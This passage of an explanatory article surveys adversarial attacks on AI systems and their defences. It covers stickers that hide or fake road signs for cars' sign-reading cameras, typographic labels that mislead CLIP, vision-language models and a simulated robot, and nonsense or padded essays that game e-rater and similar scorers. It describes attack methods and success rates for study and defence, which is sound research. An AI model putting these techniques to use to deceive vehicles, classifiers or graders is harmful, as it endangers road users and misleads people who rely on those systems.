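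The researchers ran the tests on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep conditions similar. For each test, they put up a real stop sign or 25 mph sign, with or without stickers, and drove past it three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time, so when a car failed to display a sign with stickers, the stickers were very likely the cause.

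Each of the three attacks had two versions, one designed on the surrogate model Faster R-CNN and the other on YOLOv5. Each version was tested on five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 tests. The stickers hid the sign every time in two tests and never in the other 28. Both successes involved C2's stop-sign display. RP2 worked with stickers designed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked with stickers designed on YOLOv5. Both failed when the surrogates were swapped, and neither attack could hide a speed limit from C2.

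The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the three original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent on unfamiliar models. The original results also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported rate and had fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed in all ten tests here.

Three runs are too few to establish that an attack always or never works. An attack that works 58 percent of the time, as McAfee's tape did, would fail in all three runs about 7 percent of the time and succeed in all three about 20 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed their results, because the camera captures several images of the sign on each drive. They estimate that 30 runs per test would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

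They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all five brands on their list, although they tested only four, and assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells. Without the untested brand, the share would fall to between 19 and 30 percent, depending on which brand that is.

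### Why one good look can be enough

The original papers measured attack success at the level of the model, by counting the camera frames in which it failed to detect the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it at the level of the system, by counting the drives in which the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to be displayed before the car reaches it, but the tested cars displayed a new speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign.

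The difference matters because a car can keep a sign in memory. To test this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C1 kept nothing in memory, but C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 went on displaying a stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit after passing it.

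Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one frame to the next, typically drops the object within three seconds of last detecting it. These three cars instead kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

For someone trying to hide a sign, this is a serious obstacle. Suppose the camera has m separate moments on the approach at which it could register the sign, and the attack has probabilities p₁ to pₘ of working at each. One failure is enough for the car to store the sign, so the attack has to work at every moment:

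P(sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

An attacker who wants the car to display a sign that isn't there benefits from the same memory. If q₁ to qₘ are the probabilities of producing a false detection at each moment, the attack fails only if it fails every time:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)

If a car checks for a sign at ten independent moments as it approaches, an attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack with only a 30 percent chance of producing a false sign at each moment has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, chance of making the car display it at least once.

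An average over all the frames doesn't show this. If stickers never work on the far half of the approach and always work on the near half, they succeed in 50 percent of frames, but a car with this kind of memory registers the sign early and displays it every time. The car would also display a false sign every time if that sign worked in the same frames.

### Applying the formula to the published attacks

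The number of moments, m, depends on how long the sign is in view. If the camera can detect the sign from d metres away, the car travels at v metres per second, and a sign takes t seconds to register, then m = d/(v × t). Wang and colleagues measured each attack's success over 5-metre stretches of the last 30 metres, so their version of the formula raises the success rate for each stretch to the power of the number of moments in that stretch. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over registration times from 0.05 to 1 second.

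The next table shows how well the rebuilt attacks hid a stop sign from the models they were designed on.

| Attack | Average share of frames | Worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated share of whole approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked in every frame between 25 and 30 metres from the sign but in only a tenth of those between 5 and 10 metres, and most cars would register the sign from the closer stretch alone. Against the six unfamiliar research models, the attacks succeeded on average in 39.1 percent of frames but in only an estimated 12.6 percent of approaches. The second figure is much closer to the 6.67 percent on real cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on them.

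The results for the individual cars support this explanation less well. All six attacks on C1 failed, even though it had no such memory for signs. The only two successes were against C2, which did have one. If memory were the main obstacle, the attacks should have worked better on C1 than on C2. Four cars are too few to rule the explanation out, but the attacks on C1 may have failed because its model differed from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they could only speculate that C2 was more vulnerable because, for example, its maker had adjusted it to avoid false alarms.

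The formula also implies that the attacks would succeed more often at normal driving speeds than in the car-park tests. If a car needs one second to register a sign that is visible from 30 metres, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90 percent of the time on each chance would then hide the sign on 24 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 79 percent at 30 mph. The 6.67 percent might therefore have been higher at road speeds, but the researchers could not safely drive faster.

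These calculations treat the moments as independent, but they probably aren't. The stickers and the light stay the same throughout the approach, so a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 19. If the attack always succeeded or failed at every moment together, a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment would remain 90 percent for the whole approach, and a 30 percent chance of a false sign would remain 30 percent. The real chances probably lie between these figures and the calculated ones, so the formula may make hiding a sign look harder than it is and inventing one look easier.

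### False signs and misread signs

SIB also presents a poster that makes a model detect a stop sign where there is none. In tests on the model it was designed for, the poster succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding stickers did. But after allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues estimate that the poster would succeed on 87.6 percent of approaches and the stickers on 45.1 percent. On models the attacks were not designed for, the estimates are 64.2 and 12.4 percent.

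Memory can also mean that technical improvements have little practical effect. SIB proposed placing a small pattern inside a larger one to make the poster work at both short and long range. Wang and colleagues added this design to an RP2 poster, which raised its average success rate per frame by 22 percentage points. But the estimated share of successful approaches rose only from 98.2 to 100 percent, because the simpler poster already had so many chances to be detected at least once. These are estimates from research models. The researchers didn't test false signs on the four cars, so they don't know how often a real system would accept one.

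A defence against false signs has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, whereas a defence against hiding real signs needs to work at only one. A carmaker that judged its defences only by how well they kept real signs visible could therefore overestimate how well they work against false ones.

McAfee's tape makes a car read one number as another. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for later work but explained how a car's memory of signs would affect them. If the car keeps its first reading, the tape has to work when the sign is still far away. If each new reading replaces the last, the tape has to work just before the car passes the sign, when the digits are largest and easiest to read. In either case, the result depends mainly on one moment, while a hiding attack has to succeed many times in a row. McAfee's 58 percent already reflects whichever rule the EyeQ3 followed,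 because the researchers counted what the car displayed, not what its model detected in each frame.

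## Handwritten labels that change what an image model reports

In a typographic attack, someone writes the name of one thing on a piece of paper and puts it beside another thing, and the image model may report the thing named on the paper. The writing is legible, unlike the road sign number that McAfee's tape made hard to read. The attack works on models that learned to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021.

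### How CLIP matches a picture with a caption

CLIP can compare a picture with any captions the user supplies, whereas an ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes. It contains two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called a vector. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. Training adjusted the encoders so that a picture's vector pointed in a direction more similar to that of its own caption's vector than to those of other captions.

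To classify a picture, the user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|)

Here p is the picture's vector and c is the caption's. The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and |p| and |c| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

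Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a written word competes with an object. Suppose the first number stands for apples and the second for iPods, so the apple caption has the vector (1, 0) and the iPod caption has (0, 1). A photo of an apple has the vector (3, 0), which has a similarity of 1 with the apple caption and 0 with the iPod caption. A note saying "iPod" adds 4 to the second number. The vector is now (3, 4), with a length of 5, so its similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 with the apple caption and 4/5 = 0.8 with the iPod caption. CLIP picks the iPod caption, although the apple's contribution to the vector is unchanged.

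The example assumes that a written word affects the same number as a picture of the thing it names. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP's image encoder that behave like this. One responds to photos of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Such units probably form because writing in a picture often matches its caption, as on a shop sign or a product's box. The writing was a good cue until someone had a reason to fake it, as was the word "family" on the lettings site.

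### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, put wrong labels on several household objects. The best-known was a Granny Smith apple. CLIP recognised the apple without a label, but classified it as an iPod when they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. OpenAI pointed out that this kind of attack needs only a pen and paper.

A few labelled objects don't show how often the attack works, so *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes an automated version. The researchers added the same text in eight fixed places to 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They tested a simple classifier trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder, and counted a success when the target class became the most likely one. Photos that the classifier had already put in that class didn't count.

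| Text added | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. "Trash" and "meow" are not the names of their target classes, so the attack can work with words associated with a class as well as with its exact label. These rates are a poor guide to how well a random word would work, because the researchers searched for effective ones, some by looking inside the model for units that responded to particular text and others by trying short class names. Someone who only wants the model to mistake an apple for an iPod doesn't need that search and can write "iPod" on the label.

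Within days, Stanislav Fort tried the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes (*Pixels still beat text*, 2021). He wrote the class names by hand, scanned them and pasted them onto the pictures. He gives examples of wrong labels changing CLIP's answer, but no success rate. He did measure the effect of correct labels, which fixed all 1,263 of CLIP's mistakes on 10,000 pictures and raised its accuracy from 87.37 to 100 percent. This is strong evidence that writing affects CLIP's answers, but it doesn't show how often a wrong label would make CLIP misclassify a picture it already recognised.

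Fort also compared labels with an optimised attack. After a label had changed CLIP's answer, he used the gradient to make barely visible changes to the pixels, which easily switched the answer to a third class. Adding another label could then switch it again. The pixel changes often failed when he confined them to the label, perhaps because it covered such a small area.

### Can the model register both the apple and the note?

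Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, objected in his Alignment Newsletter to calling this an elementary mistake. He argued that CLIP may represent an apple with a note on it, but the test allows only one class as the answer. In the two-number example, the image's vector (3, 4) still contains the apple's 3. If the caption "an apple with a note saying iPod" also had the vector (3, 4), its similarity to the image would be 1, and CLIP would choose it over the other two captions. On this view, the error occurs because each of the two captions offered leaves out part of the image.

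The writer Gwern Branwen replied that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible", and that better captions had already solved the problem. Shah then reported that better captions greatly reduced the effect and took this as evidence that CLIP registered both.

If Shah is right, the image encoder's output should still contain information about the object after someone adds a label, and a system that can use this information should be able to answer correctly when the user clearly asks about the object. Later studies provide evidence on both points.

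### The same photograph with and without the word

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with a collection of 1,162 photographs. Nine people took them with different phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word or phrase, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The collection has 660 object labels and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn".

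The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's own colour, leaving it blank. In the other, they typed the same word onto the blank note. Each model then had to choose between the object and the written word. CLIP and similar models compared the picture with captions for the two. Conversational models answered the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" by picking one of the two.

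The table shows how often five of the models chose the object. LLaVA is a family of open models that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. The two versions in the table differ mainly in the language model.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14-336 (a CLIP model from OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| LLaVA, smaller language model (8 billion parameters) | 98.09% | 39.50% | 44.04% |
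| LLaVA, larger language model (34 billion parameters) | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

The blank-note version is a clean counterpart, the same input without the adversarial change. Both versions show the same object and the same note in the same light, so none of these can explain why ViT-L-14-336 did so much worse on the handwritten one. The forced choice can't explain the drop by itself either, because the model had the same two options both times. The researchers digitally edited the blank notes but not the handwritten ones, but this difference doesn't explain the drop, because they also edited the typed versions and the model did even worse on those. The pairs therefore establish that the writing caused the drop.

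A model that guessed between two options would be right half the time, so if the writing had only made the pictures harder to interpret, accuracy should have fallen towards 50 percent. ViT-L-14-336 fell well below that, choosing the written word for about two-thirds of the photographs, so the writing must have drawn it towards the wrong answer. For models that stayed above 50 percent, the score alone doesn't show whether the writing did the same or only made the pictures harder to interpret. Testing them with written words that weren't among the options would help to separate the two effects.

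The written word in the test is also always one of the classes the model can choose. A shop that uses CLIP to sort photos into clocks and lamps would never get the answer "taxi", though a note with that word might still change whether "clock" or "lamp" scores higher. An attacker therefore has a better chance if he knows or can guess the system's classes.

### Which models the writing affected most

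Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models that, like CLIP, match images with text. Handwritten words lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed words by 36. These averages include 13 models that had much less training and whose accuracy fell by almost nothing. Those 13 got only 73 to 91 percent of the blank-note photographs right, and they had probably not learned to respond to writing. Without them, the average drop for handwritten words is about 30 points.

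The researchers conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwriting, which would make testing much cheaper. Among the image-text models that recognised over 90 percent of the objects beside blank notes, the two kinds of writing gave the same result on about 85 percent of photographs. But when the results differed, usually only the typed word fooled the model. Typed words are useful for comparing such models, but they overstate how often a handwritten note would work.

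Larger notes misled the image-text models more often. The size of the model made no noticeable difference, but its training data did. One model trained on a large pool of web pictures chose the object in 88.72 percent of the handwritten photographs. A model with the same design chose it in only 71.15 percent after training on pictures from that pool that an OpenAI CLIP model had judged a good match for their captions. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this selection passed on CLIP's weakness. It may have done so by favouring pictures that contained words from their own captions.

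The LLaVA results support the first part of Shah's objection. Both versions in the table use ViT-L-14-336 as their image encoder, but the one with the larger language model chose the object more than twice as often. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about the object that the smaller version did not use. Other factors matter too, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored just 71.01 percent.

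The results give less support to the idea that a clear question is enough. The researchers asked which entity the picture showed, so the correct answer for a clock beside the word "taxi" was the clock. But the smaller LLaVA chose the written word in most photographs. Adding the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made little difference to the models tested. This doesn't contradict Shah's report about better captions, because neither question let the model answer that the picture showed a clock with a note beside it. But someone sorting photographs by object needs a model to name the object correctly, and several models couldn't do that reliably.

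Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did much better, but the writing still affected them. Claude got about 103 photographs wrong with the handwriting visible and 8 with it covered, while GPT-4o got 37 and 6 wrong. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so these figures don't show how well later models would do.

### The attention heads that pick up text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of several CLIP image encoders to explain how the writing affects the answer. These encoders divide a picture into square patches and process them through a series of layers, along with a summary vector. CLIP compares the final version of this vector with the captions. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from the patches to the summary vector, and each head gives some patches more weight than others.

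The researchers added wrong labels to pictures and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the written word from the summary vector after each layer. The object became gradually easier to identify with each layer. The word was hard to identify in the first half of the encoder but became much easier in the second half, and by the last layer the classifiers identified it over 99 percent of the time. The summary vector therefore contains information about both, as Shah had suggested.

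Next, the researchers looked for the heads that supplied the word. They typed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated the following share for every head and photograph:

share = attention to the patches with text / attention to all patches

Each head's score was the sum of its shares. A few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, had unusually high scores. The word became easy to identify from the summary only after the layers containing these heads.

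This timing suggests that the heads carry the word into the summary, but it could be a coincidence. To test this, the researchers changed the heads' attention to the patches. The written words had less effect on the answer when attention was shifted from the patches to the summary itself, and more effect when attention to the patches was increased. This is much stronger evidence than the timing that the heads help cause the errors.

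### Switching the heads off

Hufe and colleagues turned this finding into a defence, also called Dyslexify. It goes through the heads from highest score to lowest and tries blocking each one's contribution to the summary. If that improves accuracy on pictures with wrong labels, the head stays blocked. The process stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row fail to help. It never blocked more than about a tenth of the heads, and the model needed no retraining.

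The researchers tested the method on five sizes of CLIP model. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with wrong labels typed on them rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the unlabelled pictures changed by less than 1 point. They also compared the method on one model with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra piece of text to put before each class name in the captions.

| Test pictures | No defence | Dyslexify | Defense-Prefix |
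|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (photographed labels) | 54.40% | 71.00% | 62.20% |
| PAINT (photographed labels) | 61.81% | 76.36% | 71.82% |
| Disentangling (photographed labels) | 50.56% | 60.56% | 82.78% |
| ImageNet-100 (no added labels) | 79.76% | 79.52% | 81.70% |

Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets of photographed labels, but much worse on the third. Neither solved the problem, since even with Dyslexify the model got 29 percent of the RTA-100 pictures wrong. Hufe and colleagues also tested a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Adding misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points.

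The improvement shows that the encoder had enough information to recognise many of the objects it had got wrong. When the summary contained less of the written word, the best-matching caption was more likely to name the object. But the defence makes the model worse at using helpful text, so it suits a skin-lesion classifier better than software that reads product labels.

Dyslexify may also help less in systems like LLaVA, which use the individual patches as well as the summary. It keeps the word out of the summary but leaves it in the patches, where the language model could still pick it up.

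Researchers normally test a defence against attacks designed to beat it. Hufe and colleagues say this wasn't feasible for Dyslexify because typographic attacks don't provide a gradient to follow. But a manual attacker doesn't need a gradient, and could try larger letters, a different position or a related word. The published results cover only labels that nobody had adapted to Dyslexify, so they may overstate how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

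### A robot that fetches the label

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a typographic attack on a robot in a simulated home, using an existing software agent, HomeRobot. In each episode, the robot had to find a named object, pick it up and put it down in a given place.

HomeRobot normally recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which doesn't respond to written words in the way CLIP does. To test the attack, the researchers therefore kept DETIC for locating objects and added CLIP to decide which one was the target. CLIP compared a cropped picture of each object with the name of the target, and the robot accepted the object with the highest similarity if that similarity was above 0.28.

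In trials without stickers, the target scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. The researchers then placed a printed sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's expected route, where the robot would see it before the target. These stickers scored in the same range as the target, so a threshold high enough to reject them would have rejected the target too.

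Shah's objection is weaker here because CLIP scored each crop against a single name instead of choosing between an object and a written word. A sticker could therefore push a crop past the threshold regardless of what else CLIP detected in it. The robot had to identify cups, and a high similarity to the word "cup" didn't establish that the object was one.

Without the attack, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 episodes. It failed to find the object in 860, to pick it up in 159, to reach the destination in 121 and to put the object down in 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack on the 59 episodes in which the robot had reached the destination, so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker rather than to the robot's usual failures.

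The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8 percent. Counting only the episodes this robot could handle makes the cause of the errors clearer, but it leaves out 95 percent of the episodes. The rate might be different for a more capable robot that could complete the others.

In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up an object in front of the sticker. The attack disrupted the task, but the results give little support to the paper's more serious scenario, in which a robot hands someone a harmful object. Researchers could test that scenario by putting the label on a different household object and counting how often the robot delivers it.

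The success rate also doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of adding a new object to the route. Repeating the episodes with a blank sticker in the same place would separate them. The similarity scores suggest the word was responsible, since other objects stayed below the threshold when there were no stickers.

The robot's memory made the attack more effective. Once CLIP mistook a sticker for the target, the robot stored the sticker's position on a map as the target's location. In several episodes, the robot explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then returned to the sticker. As with the false road signs, an attacker who wants a system to detect something that isn't there may need to succeed only once.

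Iranmanesh and Liu justify adding CLIP by saying that other robots already use it or similar models to recognise objects. They also report fooling EmbCLIP, an independently developed agent that uses CLIP to find objects but can't pick them up. This makes it more plausible that other robots built around CLIP share the weakness, but the 67.8 percent figure applies only to the modified HomeRobot.

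## Nonsense that earns high marks from essay-scoring software

Labels fool image models because the writing in a picture usually matches what the picture shows. Traditional essay-scoring software has a similar weakness because it scores essays on things it can count, such as length and rare words, which usually go along with good writing. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate school entrance test, has published detailed research on how people can fool its scorer, e-rater.

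### How a program marks an essay without understanding it

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring software in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities a marker cares about, such as a good choice of words, from measurable substitutes, such as the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words. Les Perelman, a prominent critic of automated scoring who directed university writing programmes for thirty years, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the method of scoring by such substitutes has hardly changed since.

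Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, describe a version of e-rater with about ten features, covering grammar, spelling, usage, style, vocabulary level, organisation, and how closely an essay's words resemble those of good and bad essays on the same topic. Length could also count. The developers fit a weighted sum of the features to the marks that people have given thousands of essays. The usual method, linear regression, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of (human mark − formula's mark)² over all the essays.

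Suppose a town library runs an essay competition and marks the entries from 1 to 6 with this formula:

mark = 1 + 0.5 × (length in hundreds of words) + 0.2 × (rare words per hundred) − 0.1 × (errors)

Suppose a student writes 300 words on why the library should open on Sundays, with four rare words per hundred and three errors. Her mark is 1, plus 1.5 for length and 0.8 for rare words, minus 0.3 for errors, which makes 3. If she pastes in the whole essay a second time, the length and the number of errors double, and the mark rises to 1 + 3 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 4.2. If she then replaces plain words with rare ones until there are ten per hundred, the mark rises to 5.4, although the essay contains no new ideas and is harder to read.

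People who write well under time pressure tend to write more, so length is a good sign of quality in honest essays. But a writer trying to fool the software can add length without improving the essay. Perelman compares such features to a house full of bookshelves, whose owner is probably well read but may have had a decorator buy the books by the foot.

A scorer can agree closely with human markers and still give nonsense high marks. In a study summarised in a compendium of GRE research, ETS researchers removed the two e-rater features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic. On one of the two types of GRE essay, e-rater's marks then had a correlation of 0.79 with a human marker's, compared with 0.80 with those features and 0.74 between two humans. The researchers concluded that human markers gave little weight to content, and ETS adopted the simpler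 version for the GRE. But honest candidates who have something to say usually write competently too. If content and writing quality vary together, a scorer that ignores content can match human marks until someone deliberately writes an essay that has one without the other.

### ETS invites people to fool its scorer

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, it tested whether people could fool the software. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to the ETS compendium, the 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it used. They knew much more than a black-box attacker would, but they apparently couldn't test their drafts on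 the software.

The researchers asked each writer for two essays on each of two questions, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. They received 63 essays, and the writers had made a prediction for 54 of them. Two trained readers, who knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer had intended, marked every essay from 1 to 6. The researchers then compared e-rater's mark with the average of the readers' marks.

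| Writer's prediction | Essays | Correct | Correct by at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater's mark will be too high | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| E-rater's mark will be too low | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The last column leaves out differences of half a point, which can arise because the two readers disagreed with each other. Even without these, the writers found it much easier to raise a mark than to lower it. One likely reason is that anyone can add the features that e-rater rewards, while an essay good enough to impress two readers will usually have them already.

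The largest differences between e-rater's scores and the readers' came from repetition. Some writers repeated a set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated a single paragraph but reworded its first sentence, changed a few key words and reordered the rest. According to NCTE, an American association of English teachers, some essays with repeated paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers. Rambling and faulty logic also succeeded when the writer used relevant words and complex sentences.

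The two readers' marks on these essays correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. Later versions of e-rater reached 0.76 or more on ordinary GRE essays, so a scorer's agreement with people on honest essays is a poor predictor of how it will score essays meant to fool it. The study is less informative about individual tricks. It included no clean versions of the essays, such as one with each paragraph appearing only once, so we can't tell how much the repetition added to the marks.

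Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might be inaccurate as the only marker in an important exam. ETS later added filters for repeated words and off-topic essays, and began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008.

### The BABEL generator

Filters for repetition and topic don't check whether an essay makes sense. *Erater robotic essay grader effectiveness*, a news article from 2012, describes an essay that blamed high tuition fees on greedy teaching assistants with private jets. E-rater gave it a 6. The essay's claims were absurd, but a reader could follow them. Two years later, Perelman showed that an essay could get a high score even if a reader couldn't follow it.

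He and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, meeting once a week for four weeks. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces about 500 words of more or less grammatical nonsense. An essay on snow and holidays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

Perelman reports that BABEL essays got high scores from all four scoring programs the group could access: e-rater, LightSide, My Access and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. He gives detailed results only for e-rater. Pearson, which makes another scorer, refused him access because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

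To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's GRE practice website and submitted 19 pairs of essays. He lengthened some by mixing paragraphs from two BABEL essays on the same keywords. All 38 essays got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000. This suggests that length helped, but Perelman doesn't give the lengths of the 22 essays with lower marks, which may have been just as long.

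The BABEL program appears to fill in grammatical patterns with randomly chosen words. It doesn't search for the words that would raise a score most, and it never checks its output against a scorer. The idea came from people who had read ETS's published description of e-rater's features and guessed that an essay could have all of them without meaning anything. BABEL is therefore a manual attack that a program can repeat with almost no effort. Someone with a thesaurus could write one such essay in an afternoon, but writing 100,000 by hand would be impractical.

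### A flag for BABEL essays

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), a study by ETS researchers, used BABEL to generate 106,239 nonsense essays on 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its existing filters flagged none. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower marks on most of the tasks, but they were still much higher than the essays deserved.

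Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using the same features that e-rater uses to calculate marks. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. E-rater's formula had given BABEL essays credit for their unusual vocabulary, but the classifier could use the same feature to identify them, because their values on it didn't overlap with those of real essays.

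The researchers also ran the flag on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the number for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them unfit to score.

This is strong evidence that the flag catches ordinary BABEL essays and rarely affects honest candidates. But all the nonsense came from the same unmodified generator, so the result doesn't show how well the flag would work against an attacker who adapts. Cahill and colleagues expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify, although the nonsense may also raise their scores less.

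They also tried a more general measure, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of all pairs of content words in an essay. It is low when the words are barely related, whether or not they are rare. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, in which candidates compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably, so this measure alone would miss some nonsense or flag some real essays.

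The flag also does not change the scoring formula. Perelman points out that the 2016 version still gave a 5 to nearly all the BABEL essays on the fifth task. An essay that avoided the flag would keep that score unless a person also read it.

### Human second marks

In important exams, a person usually reads the essays too. Monaghan and Bridgeman accepted in 2005 that people could fool e-rater with "clever nonsense", and they proposed using it only to check human marks. If e-rater's mark disagreed with the first human marker's, a second person would read the essay, and e-rater's mark would never count towards the score. They report a test of this on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. About 15 percent of essays needed a second reader. The resulting scores were within half a point of the person's score on the other test 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent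 for two human markers.

Averaging one human mark with e-rater's did slightly better, at 77.7 percent, and ETS later chose this method for the GRE. If the two marks differ too much, a second human reads the essay and ETS discards e-rater's mark.

This rule catches obvious nonsense better than it catches mild padding. Suppose it allows a gap of one point. A BABEL essay that gets a 1 from the human and a 5 from e-rater goes to a second human and gains nothing. But if an essay deserves a 3 and gets a 3 from the human, while padding raises e-rater's score to 4, no second human reads it and the candidate gets 3.5.

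### What a candidate could do in an exam

Both sides agree that candidates can't use BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues think it unlikely that any student would write such incoherent text during an exam. Perelman calls the flag a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because he built BABEL to expose what e-rater ignores rather than to help anyone cheat. He argues that candidates can still memorise long words and pad their sentences.

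Bejar and colleagues at ETS replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate might after memorising a list. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80 to 90 percent of the essays got the same mark from e-rater as before. Perelman replies that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The experiment suggests that a few impressive words gain little, but it doesn't show how much a well-coached candidate could gain by using many of them in a longer essay.

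Memorised passages may be a more practical method. ETS researchers found that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human markers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long, well-written passages that are slightly off the topic. Another possible reason, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses about half of the errors people make with "a" and "the", which may favour native speakers of Mandarin. The gap in marks is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

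Surveys are also inconclusive. In one described in the ETS compendium, 4 percent of 199 GRE candidates reported memorising essays, but only about a tenth of those contacted replied. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) presents a detector for memorised templates, so at least one testing company considers them a problem. But the detector's developers had lost their original labels and couldn't report how often people agreed on which answers were templates.

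### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

In 2020, a 12-year-old studying at home in Los Angeles got 50 percent on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother, Dana Simmons, realised that software had marked them.

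Simmons guessed that the software graded answers on keywords. She and her son found by trial and error that two full sentences followed by a list of relevant words would get full marks. One question was about how Constantinople's location had helped the Byzantine empire. The boy's list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India", according to a report by The Verge that Low (2020) reposted. The Independent quotes Simmons as saying that her son went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

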